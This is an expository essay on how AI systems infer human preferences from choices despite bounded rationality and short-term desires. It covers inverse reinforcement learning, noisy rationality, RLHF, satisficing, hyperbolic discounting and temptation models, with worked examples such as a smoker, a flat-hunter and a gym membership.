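# Bounded Rationality and Short-Term Desires in Inferring Human Preferences for AI

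## How an AI infers preferences from choices

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have long used it, mostly to predict how people will respond to a new tax, price or policy. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up around 2000 because nobody can write down in advance everything a useful machine should take into account, so the machine has to learn some of it from people. Route planners, recommender systems and chat assistants all infer preferences in some form.

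People's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. They decide with limited knowledge, computation, time and attention, which economists and psychologists call bounded rationality. They also act on short-term desires, which are strong when the desired thing is near and which they may reject on reflection. For example, someone who has resolved to quit smoking might still light a cigarette after lunch. An AI that assumes that people want whatever they choose will conclude that this person wants cigarettes, and may start supplying them.

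### Reward functions, policies and planners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y when they value X more. Long lists of comparisons are awkward to compute with, so researchers condense them into a reward function (economists say utility function), which gives each outcome a number based on how much the person wants it.

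A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. A commuter's policy covers which road she takes on a clear morning, which one she takes in the rain, and what she does when the bridge is closed. Someone who watched her for long enough could write down most of her policy, but they could not observe her reward function directly.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define the planner as the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. The planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. For example, two commuters may care equally about arriving early and still take different roads, because one checks the traffic and the other doesn't think to.

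The simplest assumption about the planner is that people pick the best available option. This assumption underlies revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version, if someone takes X when Y is also available, X is at least as good as Y for that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never went as far as Samuelson, but they continued to infer preferences from choices.

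Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, think choices are a good guide to preferences when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but a much worse one when people save for retirement. At four American companies, when new employees had to sign up for the savings plan themselves, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after joining. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. People's wish to save for old age probably doesn't depend that heavily on the default. Beshears and colleagues therefore separate revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests.

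Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the same kind of inference to long sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. IRL runs the other way: it infers a reward function from observed behaviour by inverting an assumed planner. In its Bayesian form, the researcher first describes the world, meaning the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and where each action leads. She then lists candidate reward functions and gives each a prior probability. For every candidate she works out how a person with that reward function and the assumed planner would act, and she compares this with what the person did. Bayes' rule gives the update:

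P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method. Engineers at Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

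The researcher has to supply the planner, which enters the calculation through the term P(actions | R). According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume that the person acts either optimally or optimally with some noise added.

### Noisy rationality

Strict optimality is a brittle assumption. If a driver who wants the fastest route misses one exit, an AI that believes in perfect planners must conclude that she did not want the fastest route. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, allows for the missed exit. People choose better options more often, and their mistakes are random:

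P(a) ∝ exp(αU(a))

The utility of option a, written U(a), includes whatever the option is expected to lead to later. The probability that the person picks an option is exp(αU) for that option divided by the sum of exp(αU) over all the options. The parameter α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α goes to infinity the person always picks the best option (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*). If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, the person picks it 62% of the time with α = 0.5, about 73% with α = 1, and more than 99% with α = 5.

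Only differences in utility matter in this formula, so adding ten to every option's utility changes nothing. Doubling α has the same effect as doubling every difference. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with mild preferences who chooses carefully, and researchers usually fix α by convention.

There is also some disagreement about what the noise is. Rawat and Rust describe two interpretations that lead to the same probabilities. Some IRL researchers treat the noise as error in optimising, while econometricians usually treat it as reasons that the chooser has but the observer cannot see, in which case the odd choice was not a mistake. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites earlier work in which the formula describes the best policy for an agent who starts out indifferent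 and has limited energy for finding out which actions are good. Noisy rationality is therefore itself a crude model of bounded rationality.

Most of the problems discussed later arise because the formula always makes the better option more likely when α is above zero. Lowering α brings the odds closer to even but never reverses them. So an AI that assumes noisy rationality and watches someone choose repeatedly between the same two things must eventually conclude that the person prefers whichever one they choose more often.

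### From choices to comparisons: RLHF

Many modern systems learn from people's judgements rather than their conduct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The agent and the reward model kept training while people compared clips of the agent's behaviour. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand. With chat assistants,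 people compare two answers to the same prompt.

To get from verdicts to rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This equation is noisy rationality with two options and α = 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), the logistic function of the difference in reward. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' scores to predict how often one beats the other. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula covers several kinds of human behavior once one has specified the options. A demonstration is a noisily rational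 choice among all the things the person could have done, a comparison is a choice between two options, and even switching a robot off is a choice between "off" and letting it continue.

The weaknesses carry over too. Bradley-Terry gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating in different comparisons. Christiano and colleagues noticed that raters sometimes get even easy comparisons wrong, so they added an assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This is sensible, but it accounts only for random error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that standard practice still holds the rationality parameter constant across raters and questions, as if every departure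 from a person's true preference were uniform noise. If most raters favor the same kind of answer for a bad reason, the reward model learns to favor it too.

### A smoker who wishes to quit

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A small calculation shows what an AI would infer about this person's preferences.

Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses. Either the person wants to smoke, and smoking is worth one unit of utility more than abstaining, or the person wants to abstain, and abstaining is worth one unit more. With α = 1, a person who wants to smoke does so on e/(1 + e) of days, about 73%, and a person who wants to abstain smokes on about 27%. Each day of smoking is therefore e (about 2.7) times as probable if the person wants to smoke, so it multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by e. If the AI starts with even odds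 and sees the person smoke five days in a row, the odds that the person wants to smoke become e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

A third hypothesis is that the person wants to abstain but gives in to the urge on 73% of days (exactly e/(1 + e)). In the table, all three hypotheses start with equal probability.

| Hypothesis | Chance of smoking on a given day | Chance of five smoked days in a row | Probability after five smoked days |
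|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to smoke | 73% | 20.9% | 49.8% |
| Wants to abstain, rarely slips | 27% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| Wants to abstain, usually gives in | 73% | 20.9% | 49.8% |

The AI is no longer nearly certain what the person wants. Two explanations, in which the person wants opposite things, fit the five days equally well. Both give a 73% chance that the person smokes on a given day and a 27% chance that they don't, so the AI multiplies both explanations' probabilities by the same number after each observation. Even after a year of such days, the odds between them are the same as the AI assumed at the start.

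Leaving out the third hypothesis is worse. Suppose the person wants to abstain but usually gives in, and the AI knows only the first two rows of the table. Over a hundred days, it will see roughly 73 with cigarettes and 27 without. The 46 extra smoked days push the odds to about 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and more data would make the AI even more confident in it.

Evidence other than the choice to smoke might reveal more about what the person wants. If the person asks a friend to hide the cigarettes, for example, that is some evidence against the hypothesis that they want to smoke. But the AI can use the request this way only if it already has some idea of how people who struggle with an urge behave, which is again an assumption about the planner, the process that turns preferences into choices.

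### Why people choose against their own wants

The formula treats all bad choices alike, but they have at least three sources, and they call for different treatment.

Random errors, such as a slip of the hand or a click on the wrong button, are the harmless kind. They have no consistent direction, so they average out, and noisy-rationality models handle them well.

Limited planning or knowledge leads people to make recurring mistakes. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An AI that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that she likes walks. Beshears and colleagues report that American workers, on average, rate their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so a worker who puts all her savings into those shares may be acting more from confusion than from an appetite for risk.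 Help often corrects such mistakes. The first person, for example, would go somewhere else if she were told that the café was closed.

A short-term desire that the person rejects is harder to deal with, because information may not change it. The smoker can know exactly what cigarettes do, plan in the morning to have none, and still smoke at noon. Psychologists and economists often describe this pattern with hyperbolic discounting, a way of weighting rewards that gives much more weight to near ones. The smoker has not made the café-goer's kind of miscalculation, because at noon the smoker does want the cigarette, despite having wanted at breakfast not to want it.

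In practice the three cases mix, and a smoker may also underestimate the danger. Still, the last case shows that what a person wants and which of those wants should count are separate questions, though revealed preference treats them as one. Beshears and colleagues keep them separate in one of the methods they propose for estimating normative preferences. The economist first fits a model of behaviour, including errors and impulses, and then adds explicit axioms about which of the fitted preferences deserve weight. Observed choices are evidence about the model, but they cannot supply the axioms, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call normative assumptions. An AI could know exactly how strong the smoker's urge and resolve are and still not know whether to hand over the packet. It isn't obvious that the resolve should always win, since people also make resolutions to please a doctor or a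 spouse.

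## Limits of knowledge, computation and attention

The smoker is torn between two wants, but even a person whose wants never conflict or change will choose badly much of the time, because finding the best option takes more knowledge and effort than people can bring to it. Nearly all chess players want to win, for example. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), estimated that sixteen moves of a middle game, eight by each player, could go about 10²⁴ different ways. Players look at a tiny fraction of these, so they sometimes miss a win.

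### Satisficing

Simon proposed that people use their aspiration level to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. Psychologists now call this rule satisficing. Simon was writing against the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows his options and their consequences and can calculate which is best. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity.

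One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, although anyone would prefer the second. This makes sense when offers arrive one after another and he has to answer each before he knows whether a better one is coming. His aspiration level also rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search usually ends in a sale. Looking for a good option rather than the best one saves much work. When Simon tried it on two chess positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The wider idea was named later, and according to Competition Policy International, the term "bounded rationality" first appeared in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

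In an appendix, Simon works out where the seller should set his price. Each day, the seller should refuse any offer below what he can expect to get by waiting and choosing his prices well from then on. To calculate that figure, he would need to know almost everything about future offers. A seller who doesn't know this will start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers he gets. Simon thought this was the kind of rationality people can manage.

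### Counting the cost of thinking

Computer scientists ran into the same problem, since a machine that computes too long may act too late. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) explain in *Resource-rational analysis* that Stuart Russell and other AI researchers responded with the idea of bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. A chess program can therefore be bounded-optimal and still lose, as long as no other program would play better on the same hardware.

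Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people and call it resource rationality. They score a way of deciding, h, by the value of the result it leads to minus the cost of the thinking it takes:

score(h) = E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h]

E is the average over possible outcomes, and u is how good the outcome is for the person. The cost is the time and mental effort that h uses, measured by what they would have been worth on other decisions. The resource-rational way of deciding is the one with the highest score among those a human brain can carry out.

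Suppose a woman is looking for a flat online. After reading a listing closely, she can rate the flat from 0 to 100, and all ratings are equally likely. Reading each listing takes time and effort equivalent to 2 points. There are always more listings to read, and she can go back to any flat she has read about.

| Way of deciding | Average rating of the flat | Average cost of reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
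| Take the first flat | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Read six listings and take the best | 85.7 | 12 | 73.7 |
| Read twenty listings and take the best | 95.2 | 40 | 55.2 |
| Take the first flat rated 80 or more | 90 | 10 | 80 |

Satisficing works best, with a threshold of 80. If she has found a flat rated 80, there is a 20% chance that the next one is better, and a better one would beat it by 10 points on average. Reading another listing would therefore gain her an average of 2 points, the same amount she loses by reading it. She should keep reading until she finds a flat rated 80 or higher. If she lost 8 points per listing, the best threshold would be 60.

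Suppose she takes the first flat on a page, rated 82, without reading about the seventh, which would have rated 97. An AI that watches her and assumes people pick the best available option will wrongly conclude that she prefers the first flat to the seventh. Assuming noisy rationality instead doesn't help if the site always lists the flats in the same order, because she will then make the same choice every time.

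### Inferring a goal from half-finished plans

To infer what someone wants despite such limits, an AI has to assume a planner that has them. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that searches partway for a plan and then acts. One test uses a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. The program knows the maze's layout and has to infer from an agent's moves which gem the agent is after.

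The assumed planner first draws a random search budget, which limits how many situations it can consider. It then explores ahead with some randomness, favouring routes that seem short based on the steps so far plus a rough guess of the distance left. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for a promising spot that the search has reached. Once it gets there, or if something unexpected happens on the way, it draws a new budget and plans again. Such an agent might use its key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and get stuck.

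The program uses this planner to infer the agent's goal from its moves. It starts with a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and the beginning of a plan for reaching it. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and it extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. It therefore avoids solving the whole maze for every possible goal, which ordinary IRL has to do.

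Three-quarters of the way through an episode in the maze, the bounded planner ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. A Bayesian IRL program that assumed noisy rationality did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing, mainly because the maze was too large for it to solve. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the IRL program the agents' routes in advance, it reached 80%, and at the same stage it also beat the bounded planner in the three other test worlds. It was slower in the maze, though. A quarter of the way through, it was at only 44%, while the bounded planner was already at 74%.

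These accuracy figures therefore reflect computing time more than the value of a realistic planner. A comparison with human judgement is better evidence for the realistic planner. Eight people watched ten episodes, six of which involved detours or failures, and guessed the goal as each one unfolded. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the bounded-planner program and 0.51 with those of the IRL program, even with its advance help. In one episode the agent turned back to fetch a second key, and people stopped believing that its goal was the gem it had seemed to be heading for. The IRL program still gave that gem a high probability, because under noisy rationality a reversal can easily be a random slip. When tested on plans from five volunteers, the bounded-planner program identified the goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks,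 though it had only three gems or five words to choose from.

### Inferring how far ahead someone thinks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the typical size of the search budget in advance, whereas Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat it as another unknown. They imagine an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, even if that route is not longer. Noisy rationality cannot explain this, because its formula depends on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to discover. A model in which the agent plans only a few steps ahead explains it easily.

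The program observes actions and infers both the rewards and the budgets. For each possible budget b, it calculates how likely someone with reward function R and that budget would be to take the observed action a. Then it averages over the budgets:

P(a | R) = Σ P(b) × P(a | R, b)

The program looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that best explain all the actions together. A search twenty steps deep passes through every shallower depth on the way, so the program saves computation by covering all the budgets up to the largest in a single run.

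The method did best on simulated agents that actually planned this way. In mazes with five exits, the agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality.

Most of this advantage disappeared with human data. In one game, a speaker describes a colour so that a listener can pick it out of three, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret the words. When Jacob and colleagues fitted separate budgets for players of different skill, their program identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for noisy rationality. It did slightly worse than noisy rationality when they fitted separate budgets for easy and hard rounds instead. In chess, where the budget is the number of positions searched, it predicted about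 44.2% of moves, compared with at most 43.8% for an established rival method.

The inferred budgets were more useful than the predictions. Chess players' budgets rose with their own rating, their opponent's rating and the time they had to think. In the colour game, the weakest speakers seemed not to reason about the listener at all. An AI that knew how far ahead someone was looking could give them a hint just where their search was about to fail. But the chess test assumed that everyone wanted to win, so it shows only that researchers can measure how far ahead people think when the goal is already known.

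### Inferring what a driver overlooks

People can also plan well and leave something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans over only the part of the scene she attends to. To overtake a car on the motorway, she needs to keep track of that car and of any other in the passing lane, but she can ignore one parked at the side of the road. In the model, she attends to a set of objects C with probability

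P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + bias(C))

V(C) is how well she would actually do if she planned as though only those objects existed. |C| is the number of objects, which stands for the effort of attending to them. The bias term covers habits. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

The program infers drivers' biases from their driving. Banerjee and colleagues give it the driver's reward function, so it doesn't infer the goal. In a simple grid world with 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well and biases about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers attended to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, which made the bias hard to detect from their behaviour.

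Banerjee and colleagues also tried ordinary IRL on a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. The IRL program assumed that she saw everything. It could account for her route by adding a bonus for driving on ice, making her choices more random, or changing how much she cared about later rewards, but no combination of these reproduced her behavior. She crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the best imitation mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically, and sometimes never reached the destination.

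The method also worked in ten real traffic scenes from a dataset recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, where it recovered a driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. All the drivers were simulated, however, and their behaviour came from the same model of attention that the program then fitted to it. Nobody knows yet how well the method would work with human drivers, or whether it could infer their goals and their blind spots at the same time.

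### People who are still learning

All three methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. But people who are new to a task get better at it, and may discover what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommender system observes what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. Whether it can infer her tastes depends on how she learns, and the paper analyses two possibilities.

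She might be a no-regret learner. Her regret after T films is the enjoyment she would have had from always choosing the best genre, minus the enjoyment she did have:

Regret(T) = T × R(a\*) − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)]

Here a\* is the best genre and a₁ to a_T are her choices. "No regret" means this total grows more slowly than T, so her average loss per film shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn which genre is best for her by guessing each time that her favourite is the genre she watched last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from following these guesses would be at most one unit more than the loss from her own choices.

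No method is guaranteed to learn how much a no-regret learner likes the options she does not choose. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She has no regret if thrillers are the only films she enjoys, and none if she enjoys all genres equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate of her tastes must be far from correct in at least one of them, however many nights the system observes.

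Alternatively, she might be noisily rational about her current estimates of what she likes, and those estimates might converge on the truth. Her choices then carry more information, because she keeps watching her second and third favourites, and watches them more often the more she likes them. The system can use how often she picks each genre to infer how much more she likes one than another. With a rationality parameter of 1, if she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, then thrillers are worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3 (about 1.10) more than dramas. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero, although the guarantee is weak for genres she hardly ever picks. They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for an error measure that compares choice probabilities instead of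 rewards.

The system learns more about the noisily rational viewer only because her mistakes follow a formula the system already has. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that this formula doesn't really describe people with limited ability to think. To follow it exactly in the long run, the viewer would need a perfect estimate of what every option is worth to her.

### Are biases a good use of scarce thought?

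An AI can use any of these methods without judging whether people's shortcuts are sensible. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that many are, because apparent biases such as anchoring on a first guess and hyperbolic discounting may be the best people can do with limited time and attention.

One example is probability matching: if one button pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, people tend to press the first about 70% of the time, although they would earn more by always pressing it. Vul and colleagues, whom Lieder and Griffiths cite, considered someone who decides by imagining what each button might do. If pressing a button takes at most three times as long as imagining the result, it is best to imagine it once and then act, which produces matching. The calculation also implies that people should think harder and match less when more money is at stake, and experiments have found that they do.

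Better evidence comes from a rule that researchers derived before they had seen anyone use it. A computer search for efficient ways to choose between gambles found a new rule, in which a person looks only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and takes the first gamble whose payoff is high enough. In a later experiment, people used this rule in the kind of problem where it works best. But people also fall short of the best strategy. In planning tasks, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, and their choices of what to think about matched the best strategy only 55% of the time. When they have to judge quickly which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than they should.

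A sceptic can object that almost any behaviour looks rational if one is free to choose how much to deduct for effort. Whatever bar b the flat-hunter sets between 0 and 100, it is the best possible bar if one deducts (100 − b)²/200 points for the effort of reading each listing. If she takes the first flat rated above 30, for instance, the required deduction is 24.5 points per listing. Since some deduction justifies every bar, her choice of bar is no evidence for the theory.

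Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the danger and reply that the demands of thinking are real features of the brain, which researchers can measure separately. They could time the woman as she reads and test her working memory. If the effort of reading a listing turns out to be worth 2 points to her, a bar of 30 is a mistake. Where direct measurement is impossible, Lieder and Griffiths would judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't built to fit. The chess budgets pass a mild test of this kind because they rose with the time on the clock, which anyone can check.

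This is a good reply in principle, but researchers have not yet done most of the measuring. Lieder and Griffiths concede that they often still estimate the costs from the behaviour they want to explain. An older difficulty is that, according to Simon, people generally don't know what searching costs them. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't have to work this out, because evolution and experience have already given them good shortcuts. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but less so for choosing a pension, which most people do too rarely to learn from.

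Which explanation is right affects how an AI should help. If the flat-hunter's low standard is a mistake, an assistant helps her by urging her to read more listings. If reading them is burdensome enough to justify that standard, urging her to read more wastes her time, and the assistant would do better to read them for her.

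## Why desires reverse as temptation comes near

Reading listings for the flat-hunter saves her effort, but saving effort would not help the smoker who planned a day without cigarettes. The main change between breakfast and noon was that the next cigarette got closer. Economists describe the effect of such changes with a discount function, which gives the weight a person puts on a reward depending on how long they must wait for it.

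### Three ways to discount the future

Under exponential discounting, every extra day of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion. A reward t days away has weight γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. To someone with γ = 0.95, $110 tomorrow is worth $104.50 today, so she would rather wait for it than take $100 now. She would also wait if both payments were 30 days further off, because the extra delay shrinks both by the same proportion, to $21.46 for the smaller payment and $22.43 for the larger. Someone with γ = 0.85 is more impatient and would take the smaller payment in both cases.

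Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply it falls. With k = 1, a delay of d days gives a weight of 1/(1 + d), and the same two choices come out differently:

| Choice | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |

Today this person prefers to wait for the $110 next month. In 30 days, she will face the choice in the top row and take the $100. She changes her mind nine days before the $100 is due, when each payment is worth exactly 10 to her. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone ranks the same options differently as they draw near, despite learning nothing new.

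In the mid-1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proved that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, restate the theorem: a person's ranking of future rewards is certain to stay the same as time passes if and only if the weights are proportional to γᵗ. In the dollar example, the hyperbolic discounter gives a reward tomorrow 1/2 the weight of a reward today, but gives a reward in 31 days 31/32 the weight of one in 30. The smaller payment is 10/11 of the larger, which lies between those fractions, so her preference must flip. The same happens for some pair of payments whenever one more day removes a different proportion of the weight at two dates. Only under exponential discounting is that proportion always the same.

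Economists often use a simpler formula, called quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting. A reward today has weight 1, and a reward t days away has weight βδᵗ. The factor δ works like γ, while β, if it is below 1, further reduces the weight of every reward that isn't immediate, which is called present bias. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow by 100 to 55, and $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 by 55 to 50. The preference reverses as before, but only when the smaller payment becomes immediate.

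### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate give an example in which a person first decides whether to buy a gym membership and then whether to use it. Buying costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30. Going home costs nothing. The person discounts hyperbolically with weights 1/(1 + t), so the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

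which is better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is better. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has the same result. The plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = +6 at the start, and exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 once she has paid.

Her choice depends on how she deals with her own inconsistency. A naive agent makes the best plan by her current preferences and assumes she will follow it. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will do later and chooses the best first step given that prediction. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan even after she stops preferring it.

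| Agent | Buys the membership? | Exercises? | Value as judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | No | −1 |
| Sophisticated | No | No | 0 |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | +1 |

Skalse and Abate prove that all three agents would behave identically with exponential discounting. Without it, there is no agreed answer about which agent acts best, because the person wants different things at the front desk and in the changing room. Skalse and Abate leave open which agent most resembles a human.

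The sophisticated agent avoids wasting money but never gets fit. She could do better with a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises her later choices. Suppose she promises to pay a friend 2 if she buys the membership and then skips the workout. In the changing room, exercising still feels like a loss of 1, but going home would now cost her 2, so she exercises. She foresees this, so she buys the membership. She never pays the penalty, and at the start she would pay as much as 1 to have it in place. The naive agent would pay nothing for the same deal, since he expects to exercise anyway.

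### What causes the pull

The formulas describe reversals but not their cause. One family of models divides the person in two. In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one competing for control. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 version, the long-run self can overrule the impulsive self, but doing so takes effort. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a simple model of this kind, illustrated by a guest eating potato chips at a party. If a chip appeals to the impulsive self (system 1), the guest automatically takes another. The long-run self (system 2) gets to decide only after a chip that doesn't appeal. If nine chips in ten appeal, the long-run self decides about once every ten chips.

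Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the long-run self's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is a judgment about which self's wants should count, and the model would predict the same eating behavior without it.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that temptation can hurt even people who resist it. In their model each option x has a value u(x), which the person would use if nothing tempted her, and a temptation value v(x). She picks the option with the highest u + v, but having the options in front of her is worth only

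max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

The subtracted term is the pull of the most tempting option available. Suppose that for a smoker, abstaining has u = 5 and v = 0, while a cigarette has u = 1 and v = 3. With a packet in the house, the smoker still abstains, because 5 is more than 1 + 3 = 4, but the day is worth only 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 5 if there were no packet. The smoker would be glad if someone took the packet away, but an observer who looked only for reversals would miss this, because the smoker never changes plans or lights up.

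The psychologist and economist George Loewenstein put more weight on bodily states such as hunger, pain and craving. Such a state makes whatever would relieve it seem far more important than anything else, and people who are calm tend to underestimate how strongly it will affect them. Cigarettes often become tempting when they are near because their sight and smell set off a craving. On this account, delay matters less than in the discounting formulas, since a hungry shopper may fill her trolley with cakes for next week and a smoker with no craving may leave an open packet alone.

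Finally, choosing a smaller, earlier reward may reflect caution rather than impatience. Suppose a stranger offers someone $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The stranger is equally likely to be completely reliable or to have a 50% chance of vanishing each day. He therefore has a 75% chance of still being around tomorrow, so the promised $110 is worth $82.50 on average and it makes sense to take the $100. If both payments are pushed back a month, however, an unreliable stranger will almost certainly have vanished before either is due. The chance of being paid is then about 50% for both, so the $110 is the better choice.

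*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) defends an explanation of this kind, drawing partly on Peter Sozou's 1998 work. If a reward faces a known, constant risk λ of disappearing, the chance that it survives until time t is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. If the person doesn't know λ, and their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low values are more likely than high ones, the average chance of survival is exactly 1/(1 + kt). A perfectly rational person can therefore discount hyperbolically.

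But this kind of caution does not make her abandon her plan. If the stranger is still around after 30 days, he is almost certainly reliable, and she can wait one more day for the $110. So a researcher who asks on a single day about payments now and payments next month cannot tell caution from temptation. The researcher would learn more by recording a person's plan and returning when the time comes to act. People may still change their plans because they have learned something, but on average what they learn should not move them towards the immediate reward.

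### Locking in a choice or leaving it open

Another way to tell the two apart is to ask what people would pay for. Someone who expects to be tempted has a reason to restrict her later choices, while someone who expects to learn more has a reason to keep them open. The economist Marco Casari used this contrast in a 2009 experiment, and Cofone applied it to the "privacy paradox", the observation that people who say they value privacy will give away personal data for very little.

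Cofone offered 357 Americans a Starbucks voucher for completing a survey. The voucher was worth $7 if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or $5 if they kept these private. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. One group could wait for free, a second lost $1 from either voucher if they waited, and a third lost $1 if they chose at once.

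| Group | Private voucher at once | Public voucher at once | Decided later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is free (119 people) | 30 (25%) | 63 (53%) | 26 (22%) |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 24 (20%) | 77 (65%) | 17 (14%) |
| Choosing at once costs $1 (120 people) | 12 (10%) | 35 (29%) | 73 (61%) |

Seventeen people gave up a dollar to keep their options open, and 12 gave up a dollar to lock in their privacy. Cofone concludes that uncertainty, more than temptation, drives people's decisions about their data.

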